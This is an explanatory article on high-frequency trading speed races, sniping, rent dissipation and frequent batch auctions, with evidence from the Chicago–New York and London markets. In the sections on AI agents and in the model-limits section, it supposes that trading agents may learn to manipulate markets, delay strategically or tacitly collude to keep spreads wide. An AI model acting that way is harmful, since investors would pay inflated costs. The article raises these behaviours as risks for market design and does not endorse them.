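# Market rules against speed races among AI agents

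## What a speed race is and what market rules can change

A speed race is a competition in which participants spend resources to act first, because whoever is first gets the gain. The best-known races take place on financial exchanges, where high-frequency trading firms, which trade by computer in fractions of a second, pay for faster hardware and shorter cables. Much of this spending can cancel out, because when every firm buys the same faster connection, the order in which their messages arrive is as uncertain as before. Economists have proposed changes to exchange rules that would make such spending pointless or at least less harmful, and exchanges have adopted some of them.

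The same rules may matter for AI agents, meaning software built on a learned model that chooses and carries out actions, such as bidding or buying, without a person approving each one. However, much of the evidence concerns trading algorithms that people designed and ran in real markets, while research on racing among AI agents is new and relies mostly on simulations.

### How an order book rewards the first to act

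Most exchanges run a continuous limit order book. A trader sends an order to buy or sell some amount at a stated price or better. If a matching order is waiting, the exchange executes the trade immediately. Otherwise, the new order waits in the book as a quote, a standing offer that anyone can accept until its owner withdraws it. The exchange processes new orders one at a time as they arrive, and matches each with the waiting order that has the best price, or the earliest of those at the same price.

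Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $10.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $10.02. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. An investor who buys at once and sells a moment later loses those two cents, so the spread is a cost to people who want to trade immediately. The trading firms that post most of the quotes hope to earn the spread by buying at the lower price and selling at the higher. A market with many quotes close together has high liquidity, which means people can trade easily and cheaply without moving the price.

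Now public news raises the value of the share to $10.10, and every trading firm sees it at the same moment. The firm that was offering to sell at $10.02 sends a message to withdraw its quote, while the other firms send orders to buy at $10.02, for a gain of eight cents a share. Trading against a quote that news has made outdated, before its owner can withdraw it, is called sniping. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so one firm must be first even if all of them react equally fast. According to *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023), when N firms are equally fast, snipers beat the owner of the quote with probability (N − 1)/N, which is nine times out of ten with ten firms.

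The eight cents in this example are a latency rent, a profit that comes only from acting first on information others also have. Latency is the delay between an event and a participant's response reaching the market. The NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) describes how firms cut latency by getting price data early and placing their computers next to the exchange's.

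Ordinary investors fund the snipers' profit. Firms that post quotes expect to lose money to snipers, so they set their spreads wide enough to make up for it, and investors pay those spreads when they trade. In the model that Budish presents, firms can enter the race freely, and the amount investors pay through the spread equals the total that firms spend on speed. This exact equality depends on simplifying assumptions, including that public news reveals the share's value perfectly. In a real market, the spread also covers other costs and risks.

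In July 2026 Trump Media, which runs the social network Truth Social, announced an almost pure example of a latency rent: it would sell faster access to posts from the network's top accounts. CBS News' *Trump Media to sell faster access to top Truth Social accounts* quotes its chief executive as saying that markets already move on those posts. Novaknown's *Trump’s Company Sells Fast Traders a Head Start on His Official Posts* (2026) reports that the customers are mostly high-frequency trading firms, which pay up to $100,000 a month. They receive posts only after they are published. The fee pays for quicker delivery and automatic detection, which give a firm a lead only over rivals that have not bought them too.

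### How competition uses up the prize

In economics, a rent is a privileged benefit that an ordinary competitive market would not provide. Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that people will spend resources to obtain one, and that society loses those resources whoever wins. Hillman and Long (2017) retell his comparison with theft in *Rent Seeking*. The theft only transfers money, but nobody recovers the time and tools that all the would-be thieves put into planning. Rent dissipation occurs when the total spending of those competing for a prize uses up its value.

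A small example shows how far this can go. Five identical agents compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of what the five spend in total. The money is gone whether an agent wins or loses. If the other four spend 16 each, or 64 together, an agent that spends x can expect to end up with

100x / (x + 64) − x.

This is largest when x is also 16. The agent then wins one time in five, so on average it collects 20 and keeps 4. It would keep 3.1 if it spent 8, and 3.3 if it spent 24. No agent can do better by changing its own spending alone, which economists call an equilibrium. Together, the five agents spend 80 to win 100.

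The agents would all be better off if they agreed to spend 1 each. Each would still win a fifth of the time and would keep 19 on average. But an agent that broke the agreement and spent 16 while the others spent 1 would win four times in five and keep 64 on average. So an agent that knows the race is wasteful still has reason to keep racing if it cannot trust the others to stop.

Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* gives the general formulas. With n identical agents and a prize V, each agent spends (n − 1)V/n² and expects to keep V/n², so total spending is (n − 1)V/n. That total is half the prize with two agents, 90 percent with ten and 95 percent with twenty. As more agents join, each spends less, but the total rises. If anyone may join, agents enter until the V/n² they expect to keep is no more than they could earn elsewhere. With a prize of 100, entry stops at five agents if the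 alternative is worth 4, and at ten if it is worth 1.

The formulas also include how strongly spending affects the chance of winning, which a market designer may be able to change. Corchón represents this by an exponent on each agent's spending, which is 1 in the example above. If the exponent is one half, each of the five agents spends 8 and keeps 12, so the same prize causes half as much waste. If it is zero, the winner is effectively chosen at random and nobody spends anything.

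An order book lies towards the other end of the scale, since the first message gets the whole outdated quote however small its lead. Hillman and Long describe the limiting case, in which the highest spender always wins. Identical competitors then together spend the full value of the prize on average, even if there are only two of them. Real trading firms are not identical, which lowers the figure. If one competitor values the prize at 100 and its only rival values it at 50, the two spend 37.5 between them on average in Hillman and Long's solution for the same contest. Working out how much racing costs society therefore requires knowing what firms spend as well as what snipers earn, and Hillman and Long note that outsiders can rarely observe that spending.

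### Two harms and four rules

Spending on a contest is sometimes worthwhile. Corchón contrasts fights over monopoly rights, which a planner concerned with social welfare would stop, with research and development contests, which the planner might subsidise because they produce something useful. Defenders of high-frequency trading place it closer to the useful kind. They argue that it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, according to the summary of the debate in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015).

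That may well be true of automated trading as a whole without being true of the race. Budish's complaint is about the last few milliseconds. He points out that a company reports its earnings about once every eight billion milliseconds, so a gain of three milliseconds can have very little to do with what the company is worth. Computers that post quotes at low cost can narrow the spread even while sniping among them keeps it wider than it needs to be.

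According to Romero's summary, critics of high-frequency trading also worry that it makes markets unstable. This harm is separate from waste, though people often confuse the two. Investors pay for waste a fraction of a cent at a time, even in the calmest market, whereas instability is sudden. One program sells and the price falls, then other programs respond by selling too or withdrawing their quotes, which pushes the price down further before any person can step in. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2010 "flash crash" as the best-known case in which fast feedback among trading algorithms is thought to have brought a market down.

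Wasteful racing and crashes can each occur without the other. Firms could spend billions on racing in a market that never crashes, and programs that nobody paid to speed up could still cause a crash by reacting to one another. Evidence that a rule reduces waste is therefore not evidence that it prevents crashes. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued separately that batching orders would make markets more stable. They wrote that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast, and that processing orders in batches would account for their actual limits. Their theory also led them to predict that batching would leave more orders available to trade against, which would make small flash crashes less likely.

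Four rules recur in attempts to address one harm or the other. A frequent batch auction collects orders over a short fixed interval and clears them together at one price, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. A speed bump is a small deliberate delay that an exchange adds to some or all incoming orders, for instance to give the owner of an outdated quote time to withdraw it. A time-priority auction sells the right to have one's orders handled ahead of others for a set period. A circuit breaker pauses or limits trading when prices move too far too fast.

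Batching and delays are meant to shrink the prize the five agents are racing for, or to make winning it depend less on speed. Selling priority leaves the prize unchanged and is meant to turn spending on speed into a payment to the seller. The seller can put that payment to some other use, while the labour and equipment that go into a redundant cable are lost. Circuit breakers respond to sudden instability and leave the everyday race alone.

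### Why AI agents raise the question again

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to trade with one another at a speed and scale beyond direct human oversight. Because an autonomous system can make thousands of decisions in an instant, they want protective rules in place beforehand. That leaves open what the rules should do about racing and whether well-designed agents would need such rules.

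Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that good agents may not be enough. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, and most work on it concerns the system itself. Inverso and colleagues study what they call the market core, the rules that determine how orders enter, which have priority, how they match and which stay in the book. Agents that adapt may learn whatever these rules reward, whether that is speed, delay or manipulation. For example, an agent that honestly tries to get the best price for its client may discover that a faster connection gets better prices in an order book. It will then pay for one, as will every other agent with equally honest instructions. A speed race can therefore start even when every agent does as it was told.

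This is a position paper with no experiments, so it gives a reason to expect AI agents to race but does not measure whether they do. It draws on a 1993 result by Gode and Sunder, who showed that important features of a market can come from its rules even when the traders are extremely simple programs. This suggests that the rules would matter at least as much with cleverer agents.

Trading firms are expensive to set up and their staff could be doing other work, which limits how many enter a race. If an operator can start another copy of an agent at almost no cost, and the copy has few other valuable uses, many more competitors may enter. With a prize of 100 and an alternative worth only 0.25 to each competitor, Corchón's condition for entry gives twenty competitors, who together spend 95.

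Inverso and colleagues distinguish properties built into a market's rules from behaviour that the rules induce. A sound order book has two built-in properties: every trade respects priority, and once the exchange has processed the orders, every unfilled buy order is priced below every unfilled sell order. A designer who writes the rules in a formal language can hope to prove such properties for every possible sequence of orders. Sniping and speed races arise from how participants respond to the rules, and are not specified in the rules themselves. Spreads and liquidity depend on both the design and the behaviour.

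In a batch auction, the exchange treats orders in the same interval as simultaneous. One can check this rule before the market opens, but the claim that agents will therefore stop paying for speed is a forecast, since they might find some other advantage instead. Inverso and colleagues say agents may learn, among other things, to delay strategically, withdraw liquidity or avoid competing hard. They also caution that a simulation only samples what a market's rules allow to happen. A run in which no agent misbehaves therefore does not rule out misbehaviour. This limit applies to most tests of AI agents so far, which are simulations.

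Firms run by people may already probe rules in this way. Eurex, a European derivatives exchange, limits each connection to 30,000 messages a second. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, alleges that rivals got round the limit by streaming malformed packets of data that the exchange's counters did not register, so that the opening part of their order was already on its way when real market news arrived. Mosaic said that this gained a firm up to 6.4 nanoseconds, about the time light takes to travel two metres, and made it four times as likely to be first. Eurex denied that any such corrupted practice existed and said that the version it knew of complied with its rules. A court rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without ruling on the substance. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that Eurex then announced it would count every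 packet from 20 April 2026, including kinds that its old definition had left out. The limit stayed at 30,000. Market sources called the change an effective ban, while Eurex called it a clarification.

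## Chicago and New York: the case for frequent batch auctions

Trading firms paid heavily to save milliseconds before they argued over nanoseconds at Eurex. In 2010 Spread Networks completed a new fibre-optic cable between the financial markets of New York and Chicago. Older cables followed railway lines and went round mountains, while this one ran in a nearly straight line. It cost an estimated $300 million and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. A blink, by comparison, lasts about 400 milliseconds. By 2013 the cable was obsolete, because microwave links made the round trip in 8.5 milliseconds.

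In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) attribute firms' heavy spending on tiny gains in speed to the rule that exchanges handle orders one at a time. They propose that exchanges hold auctions instead, for example every tenth of a second. Their data come from real markets, where the fast traders were programs that people had designed. All of these markets handled orders one at a time, so the claim that auctions would end the speed race rests on a mathematical model.

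### One index, two prices

The S&P 500 is an index of the share prices of large American companies. People trade it in Chicago through a future, a contract whose value follows the index, and in New York through a fund that tracks the index and trades like an ordinary share. The two prices should move together, and over a minute or longer they do so almost perfectly.

Budish and colleagues used price data directly from the exchanges, accurate to the millisecond, to measure the correlation between changes in the two prices over shorter periods. The correlation is 1 if the prices always move in step and 0 if their changes are unrelated. Across the trading days of 2011, the median correlation was 0.10 over ten milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond, so two prices for the same index were almost unrelated at the speed at which trading firms operate.

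Distance explains only part of this. Light takes about four milliseconds to travel between the two cities, but the correlation over one millisecond stayed close to zero even when the researchers shifted the clocks to allow for the delay. The shares of similar companies, such as Home Depot and Lowe's, were also almost uncorrelated at these speeds. Both results arise because each security has its own order book. When the future's price rises in Chicago, the fund's price in New York doesn't change until somebody sends a message there.

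Whoever sends that message first can make money. At 1:51:39.590 p.m. Chicago time on 9 August 2011, the future's price had just jumped by about 2.5 index points and the fund's price had not yet moved. A firm that bought the fund and sold the future at that moment would lock in the difference. Traders call this arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between two prices for essentially the same thing. It is also sniping, because the firm buys from people whose offers to sell the fund are out of date.

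In an earlier draft under the same title, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) counted about a thousand such opportunities a day between the future and the fund, worth around $75 million a year in total, or roughly $300 each. Budish has since listed dozens of other pairs, including futures and funds for gold, crude oil and US government bonds. Firms also race to trade the same share on two exchanges or to react to announcements from the Federal Reserve. The researchers extrapolated from the one pair they had measured that all similar trades were worth billions of dollars a year. They called this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it is much less certain than the $75 million. Later work in London measured races directly.

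The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and, after years of heavy investment in speed, 7 milliseconds in 2011. Yet the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout. The number of opportunities rose and fell almost entirely with the volatility of prices.

The profit per opportunity did not shrink as competitors arrived, as it normally would, even though the time available to capture it fell by more than 90%. Budish and colleagues concluded that this profit is better thought of as a constant of the market's design than as a temporary inefficiency. Seven years of data on one pair of securities cannot establish that for every market, but the model gives a reason to expect it.

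### How sniping sets the spread

The model has one stock, traded on one exchange by investors and trading firms. Investors arrive at random, on average *a* per unit of time, and each wants to buy or sell one share immediately for reasons unrelated to the news. Trading firms are always present and seek only profit. Public news arrives at an average rate of *b* and moves the stock's value up or down by *J*. Every firm sees the news at the same moment and knows the stock's new value exactly.

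One firm posts quotes, offering to sell at *h* above the value and to buy at *h* below it. Each investor pays *h*, the half-spread, to trade immediately. The other firms wait to snipe those quotes.

Sniping keeps *h* above zero in this model. Without it, rivals would undercut one another until the spread disappeared, because the firm that posts the quotes has no costs of holding shares and no investor knows more than it does. When the value jumps by more than *h*, the firm's old quote is wrong by *J* − *h*.

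The half-spread must make quoting as profitable as sniping, because any firm can choose either. A firm that posts quotes earns *a·h* from investors. The total at stake in sniping per unit of time is *b*·E[max(*J* − *h*, 0)], where E is the average over the possible sizes of a jump. The formula uses a maximum because snipers gain nothing from a jump smaller than *h*. With *N* equally fast firms, the quoting firm loses the race (*N* − 1) times out of *N*, so it expects to lose that share of the total. Each sniper expects to win 1/*N* of it.

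If quoting paid better than sniping, a sniper would start posting quotes at a slightly smaller spread. If it paid worse, the quoting firm would widen its spread or take up sniping itself. The two roles pay the same when

*a·h* = *b*·E[max(*J* − *h*, 0)].

The number of firms cancels out of this equation because a firm that posts quotes loses (*N* − 1)/*N* of the sniping total to its rivals and also gives up the 1/*N* it could have won as a sniper. These add up to the full total, which investors have to cover.

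Suppose three investors and one piece of news arrive per unit of time, and the news always moves the value by 1. Then *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and *J* = 1, and the equation becomes 3*h* = 1 − *h*, so *h* = 0.25. The three investors pay 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total. Each piece of news leaves the old quote wrong by 0.75, which is the latency rent per unit of time.

Now suppose that the technology needed to compete costs each firm 0.15 per unit of time. Five firms can cover that cost. The firm posting quotes collects 0.75 from investors and is sniped in four races out of five, which costs it 0.60 on average and leaves 0.15. Each of the four snipers wins one race in five and also earns 0.15. The entire 0.75 that investors pay is therefore spent on cables and computers, and no firm makes a profit.

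In the same equation, the prize grows with the number of investors and the amount of news. If nine investors arrive instead of three, *h* falls to 0.10 because more people share the cost of sniping, but the total they pay rises to 0.90. A heavily traded share can therefore have a narrow spread and still support a larger race than a quiet one. With three investors and two pieces of news per unit of time, *h* is 0.40 and the total is 1.20, which fits the finding that opportunities became more frequent when prices moved more.

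Sniping also makes large trades more expensive. If a firm offers two shares and the news makes both offers outdated, snipers take both, but only some investors want a second share, so the firm earns less from offering it. Suppose only one of the three investors in the example wants two shares. The equation for the second share is then *h* = 1 − *h*, so the firm has to charge 0.50 for it, twice as much as for the first. Large investors face these rising costs even though nobody in the model has secret information.

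Older economic models explain spreads in a similar way. In those models, a firm that posts quotes loses money to traders who know something it does not, so it widens its spread to compensate. Here the firm learns the same information as the snipers at the same time, but still loses most races. Budish and colleagues argue that the exchange's rules therefore create this cost, and that changing the rules could remove it.

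### Why faster technology leaves the prize unchanged

The equation for *h* does not include the firms' speed. If all five replace their cables with microwave links at the same price, each race finishes sooner, but the quoting firm still loses four races in five. The half-spread stays at 0.25 and the prize at 0.75. In the data on the future and the fund, opportunities likewise became shorter without becoming less profitable.

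Cheaper technology does not help either. If the price of speed falls by half, to 0.075 per firm, ten firms can cover their costs instead of five, and together they still spend 0.75. In the contest among five agents described earlier, the competitors spent 80 to win 100 and kept the rest, but here new firms keep entering until they have used up the entire prize.

Like the agents in that contest, the firms would all gain from a truce on spending, but each would have a reason to break it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

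Investors would gain nothing from the truce even if it held. The exchange would still process messages one at a time, so the quoting firm would still lose four races in five and need a half-spread of 0.25. The trading firms would keep the 0.75 as profit instead of spending it on equipment. To lower what investors pay, a rule has to deal with sniping itself as well as the spending on it.

Some popular proposals fail this test, including a minimum resting time, which forbids a firm to withdraw a quote until it has stood for a set period. The rule is meant to slow down high-frequency traders, but Budish (2015), in *A Market Design Perspective on the HFT Debate*, argues that it would probably make sniping worse, because firms could not withdraw outdated quotes. In the model's example, a quoting firm that could never withdraw in time would lose every race, and with five firms the half-spread would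 rise from 0.25 to about 0.29.

Taxes also have problems. A tax on cancelled orders would fall on the firms that post quotes, which have to cancel them whenever the asset's value changes. A tax on trades would at least reduce the gain from sniping, but Budish expects that it would have to be large to affect the race and that investors would end up paying it.

### How a batch auction works

A frequent batch auction divides the trading day into short intervals, such as 100 milliseconds. During an interval, traders send the same kinds of orders they would send to an order book, and they can change or withdraw them until the interval ends. The exchange then uses all the orders it holds to find the price at which the number of shares people want to buy matches the number they want to sell. All trades happen at that price.

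Suppose that an exchange holds the following five orders at the end of an interval.

| Order | Shares | Price limit | Shares traded at $10.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 300 | at most $10.05 | 300 |
| Buyer B | 200 | at most $10.03 | 50 |
| Buyer C | 200 | at most $10.03 | 50 |
| Seller D | 400 | at least $10.01 | 400 |
| Seller E | 300 | at least $10.04 | 0 |

The auction clears at $10.03. At $10.04, only A would buy, and more shares would be for sale than A wants. At $10.02, A, B and C would want 700 shares between them, but D would sell only 400. A would have paid two cents more and D would have accepted two cents less, but both trade at $10.03.

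After A has bought 300 shares, 100 are left for B and C, who named the same price and each want 200. The exchange divides the shares in proportion to the size of their orders, so each gets 50, even if B's message arrived a millisecond before C's. But if B's order had been waiting since an earlier interval, B would get all 100. Budish describes this as keeping the usual priority of price and then time, with time measured in whole intervals.

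Orders that do not trade stay in the book for the next auction unless their owners withdraw them. After each auction, the exchange publishes all the orders that took part in it, so traders see much the same information as they do in a continuous market, but at regular intervals. It reveals nothing between auctions, because a trader could, for example, display a large order to mislead others and withdraw it just before the next auction.

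Most of the time, frequent batch auctions would work much like an order book. Most securities do not trade in a typical tenth of a second, so their waiting orders would carry over to the next auction. If one investor wants a few shares, the auction fills the order at the best price on offer, as an order book would. The designs differ in an important way only when news causes many programs to respond at once. An order book then ranks their messages by arrival, whereas the auction compares the prices they are willing to pay.

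The example interval between auctions fell from one second in the 2013 draft to a tenth of a second in the published paper. Some earlier economists had proposed holding auctions as rarely as three times a day, but Budish and colleagues thought this might have unintended effects, for instance on futures and options markets. They wanted the smallest change that would still stop the race. With an interval of a tenth of a second, an exchange would hold 234,000 auctions per security each day, and ordinary investors might not notice the change.

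The pause between auctions would also give programs time to run error checks. In a continuous market, these checks slow a firm down, so a firm that leaves them out gains an edge over a more careful rival. Budish points out that exchanges have trouble keeping up too. On 15 October 2014, a day of violent price swings in US government bonds, even a state-of-the-art order-matching system fell 65 milliseconds behind. These arguments about stability are less formal than the argument about sniping, and the model does not cover them.

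### Why a small lead stops paying

Suppose two firms trade in a market that holds an auction every 100 milliseconds. After a piece of news, the slower firm needs 300 microseconds to get a message to the exchange and the faster one needs 200. In a continuous order book, that lead of 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds) would be enough for the faster firm to win every race between the two.

In the auction, the faster firm's lead usually has no effect. If the news arrives in the first 99.7 milliseconds of the interval, both firms can respond in time, and a firm with an outdated quote can withdraw it. If the news arrives in the last 0.2 milliseconds, neither firm can respond before the auction. The faster firm has an advantage only if the news arrives in the 0.1 milliseconds in between.

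If news is equally likely to come at any point in an interval of length *t*, a lead of *d* matters for a share *d/t* of the news. Here the share is 0.1 divided by 100, or one piece of news in a thousand, whereas the same lead decided every race in the order book.

The share can be zero for one important kind of news, changes in the future's price, if the future in Chicago and the fund in New York both hold auctions at the same instants. Each change would become public just after an auction ended, so traders in the fund would have almost the whole next interval to respond, far longer than the few milliseconds the news takes to travel. If Chicago kept its continuous order book, the future could still jump just before the fund's auction, and the one-in-a-thousand figure would apply.

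Even that small remaining advantage disappears when more than one firm has it. In the earlier example, a slow firm is offering to sell a share at $10.02 when news raises the share's value to $10.10. If the news arrives in the critical tenth of a millisecond, the slow firm cannot withdraw its offer in time, but two fast firms can both bid for the share. If one bids $10.03, the other can win by bidding $10.04. Neither can win by being earlier, so they keep raising their bids until the price is close to $10.10, and the slow firm sells at about what the share is worth.

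A single fast firm would face no such rival and could buy cheaply, but it would rarely get the chance. In the numerical example, quotes under batching would equal the share's value, so a successful snipe would earn the full jump of 1. With one piece of news per unit of time and a one-in-a-thousand chance that its speed advantage matters, the firm would earn 0.001 per unit of time, while its technology costs 0.15. One fast firm would therefore lose money, and two or more would bid away any gains.

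In the model, firms then have no reason to buy speed, and those that post quotes don't need to charge for the risk of being sniped. Competition lowers *h* from 0.25 to zero. The three investors keep the 0.75 they used to pay, but they wait an average of 50 milliseconds for the next auction.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that all relevant information is public. Budish and colleagues made it deliberately, along with the assumptions that firms do not mind risk and can always sell a share at its true value without cost. These conditions favour the continuous order book as much as possible, so if sniping still produces a spread, the spread must come from how the exchange processes orders. This approach is good for showing that the order book has a flaw, but less useful for judging how well batching would work in a market where some investors know more than others.

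*Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) models a market that includes investors with private information. A firm that posts quotes can lose money to these investors as well as to snipers, and the effect of each risk on trading costs depends on the market's design. When nobody has private information, the model reproduces Budish and colleagues' result that batching does better than the order book, but that result may not hold in a market where private information is common. Evidence from Taiwan, discussed later, also counts against batching.

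The interval also has to be long enough to make buying speed unprofitable. With an interval of 100 milliseconds and the example's invented costs, even a lead of three milliseconds would earn a lone fast firm only 0.03 per unit of time, below the 0.15 it would have to spend. If the interval were 10 milliseconds, the same lead would earn 0.30, and buying it would be profitable. A sniper's gain also grows with the number of shares on offer, so a market with more quotes would need a longer interval.

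A longer interval makes investors wait longer, and the model does not account for any harm from the delay. That seems reasonable for someone saving for retirement who buys a fund a tenth of a second later. It seems less reasonable for a firm that has to trade in two markets at once, because the price in one may move while the firm waits for the auction in the other. In 2023, eight years after the paper appeared, Budish still listed the best interval length as an open question.

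The assumption of a single exchange is also unrealistic, since the same American share trades on many exchanges and US regulations link them. *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2014) therefore proposed a modified auction that accounts for those regulations.

Finally, the model assumes that firms compete as hard as they can. Batching removes the cost of being sniped, but the spread falls only if firms then undercut one another's quotes. AI agents that trade against each other thousands of times a day might learn not to, a possibility that Inverso and colleagues raise. If the five firms in the example were agents that had all learned to keep quoting at 0.25, investors would still pay 0.75. The agents would have no reason to spend that money on speed, which would end the waste, but they would keep it as profit.

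## London: measuring what the race costs

Budish and colleagues measured the race in one pair of securities and extrapolated to the rest. Measuring it across a whole market is harder because ordinary exchange data omit failed orders. When a sniper's order arrives too late, the exchange rejects it and the order book doesn't change, so the public record shows one trade regardless of how many firms tried to make it.

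Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, got round this by using firms' messages to an exchange and the replies they receive. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator where two of the authors worked, used its legal powers to obtain all such messages from the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The 2.2 billion messages covered the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's 350 largest listed companies. The evidence therefore comes from a real market, but people had designed the trading programs.

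### How failed messages reveal a race

Snipers mostly use immediate-or-cancel orders, which the exchange either fills at once or cancels. If the quote is already gone, the sniper receives a message that its order has expired. A firm that tries to withdraw a quote after somebody has traded against it receives a message that it was too late to cancel. The message log records both kinds of failed attempt, although they don't change the order book.

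Aquilina and colleagues count a group of messages as a race if it meets four conditions:

- At least two participants go after the same quotes, meaning the same share at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- Either two or more of them try to trade, or at least one tries to trade while another tries to withdraw its quote.
- At least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails.
- The attempts happen at the same time.

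No two messages arrive at exactly the same instant, so for the last condition the study treated messages as simultaneous if the second firm could not have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 to respond to that report. A message that arrived 100 microseconds after the first would therefore count, but one that arrived 200 microseconds after it would not, because it could be a reaction. The study calculated this cutoff separately for each race and capped it at 500 microseconds.

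Some messages arrive close together by chance. If messages arrived at random, at the average rate for a share in the FTSE 100 (the 100 largest companies), two would fall within 200 microseconds of each other on the same side of the book between one and two times a day. The actual count was 537 races a day.

### Who races, and for how much

That is about one race a minute for each FTSE 100 share. The next 250 companies averaged 70 races a day each, and a quarter of them had hardly any. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though slower races raise the mean to 79. For a typical FTSE 100 share, races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but won because the exchange's computers happened to pass it on faster.

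Aquilina and colleagues valued each race by comparing the price in the race with the midpoint between the best prices to buy and sell ten seconds later. The average race was worth about half a tick (the smallest possible price move) per share, or about £2 in total. About a fifth of races showed a loss one second later, so the news that set them off was a less reliable guide to value than the theory of sniping assumes. These are still good odds compared with those at Virtu, a high-frequency trading firm whose head has said that 51% to 52% of its trades make money.

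Six firms won 82% of the races and also accounted for most of the losses. They took about 80% of the shares traded in races but had posted only 42% of the quotes. Slower firms had posted the other 58%, and they tried to withdraw their quotes in only about 8% of the races that involved them, compared with 35% for the top six.

In the earlier model of sniping, the firm that posts quotes is as fast as its rivals, but Aquilina and colleagues show that a slow firm can also survive in that market. In the numerical example with a half-spread of 0.25, a slow firm would collect 0.75 from investors and lose all of it to snipers, because it would never withdraw its quotes in time. It would still break even, because it would have spent nothing on speed. Investors pay the same spread whether the firm posting quotes is fast or slow.

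### From £2 a race to $5 billion a year

The FTSE 350 had about 71,000 races a day, and the winners gained roughly £132,000 a day in total. Aquilina and colleagues divide this by the value of all trading to get what they call the latency arbitrage tax, which was 0.42 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). In theory the cost falls on trading outside races, and dividing by that trading alone gives a tax of 0.53 basis points, or about £53 on £1 million of shares.

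The 17% figure is this tax, 0.53 basis points, as a share of the total cost of trading immediately. Outside races, trades took place on average about 3.2 basis points from the midpoint. A market design that ended sniping would cut the cost of liquidity by 17% if firms passed on the whole saving. This is a calculation from the model, and no exchange in the study tried batch auctions.

The worldwide figure of $4.8 billion for 2018 comes from applying the tax of 0.42 basis points (0.0042%) to the value of share trading on exchanges around the world, which the paper's results imply was about $114 trillion. The same method gives about £60 million a year for the UK.

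The calculation assumes that racing takes the same share of trading everywhere as it did in London in 2015. That matters most for the United States, which accounts for about $2.8 billion of the total. American shares trade on many more exchanges than British ones, which gives prices more chances to differ between exchanges, so the true American figure could well be higher. The trading data also include some exchanges' opening and closing auctions, where this kind of race does not arise, and omit private trading venues where it does.

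Even within London, the answer depends heavily on how close together messages must be to count as simultaneous.

| Time window | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Share of FTSE 350 volume in races | Tax on all trading (basis points) | Possible cut in cost of liquidity | Worldwide prize, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main method, about 200 microseconds on average | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% | $4.8 billion |
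| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The average profit per race is similar in all three rows, so the totals differ mainly because a longer window includes more races. A longer window also includes firms that are fast but not among the fastest, and may include some that were reacting to the first trade. The "$5 billion" is best read as a few billion dollars, because the upper estimate is almost four times the lower one.

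In 2016, before these results appeared, the head of a high-frequency trading lobby group called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". That claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that races account for a fifth of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues consider the tax too small for ordinary households to worry about when they save for retirement, but large investors have more reason to care.

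### What the $5 billion leaves out

The $5 billion is an estimate of the annual prize in these races, not of what firms spend to win it. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, gives the same figure as the social waste from the arms race. That would be right only if firms spent the entire prize on racing, as they do in the model. Six firms won most of the races in London, and they may have kept some of the money as profit, in which case the waste is smaller.

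The version of Aquilina and colleagues' study that the Financial Conduct Authority published in 2020 lists what firms buy, including undersea cables, specialised chips and the time of skilled staff. Virtu's average pay was about $445,000 per employee in 2018. The study does not add up these costs, which would be difficult because the same staff and equipment also support useful trading.

The study does not measure the benefits of fast trading either. Taibi and colleagues cite research that found automated trading narrowed spreads, particularly for large companies, and that high-frequency traders bring new information into prices. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic markets made trading cheaper, but point out that most of the improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. This suggests that the last few microseconds of speed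 contribute little, though it does not show how much investors would lose, if anything, if prices adjusted slightly later.

Some races also fall outside the theory. In about 12% of all races, the best price on offer had just improved, which suggests that firms were rushing to accept an attractive new quote rather than an outdated one. The method misses some competition too, because a firm that sees it is too late may not send an order.

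### Evidence since 2023

The race has become faster since 2015. Deutsche Börse, which owns Eurex, reports in *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) that about ten firms reacted to news in Eurex's most active products in less than 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The exchange's own equipment accounted for 2,787 nanoseconds, so the firms were all within 43 nanoseconds of the technical minimum. Deutsche Börse trims the firms' connecting cables so that their lengths differ by at most 35 centimetres, which a signal travels in 1.75 nanoseconds.

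There is less evidence on how much money is at stake. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports that Mosaic Finance, the firm in dispute with Eurex, tested the disputed technique over ten trading sessions in 2024 and estimated its own lost revenue at €75 million a year. That is more than Aquilina and colleagues estimated for the whole UK share market, but it is an extrapolation by a firm with an interest in the dispute.

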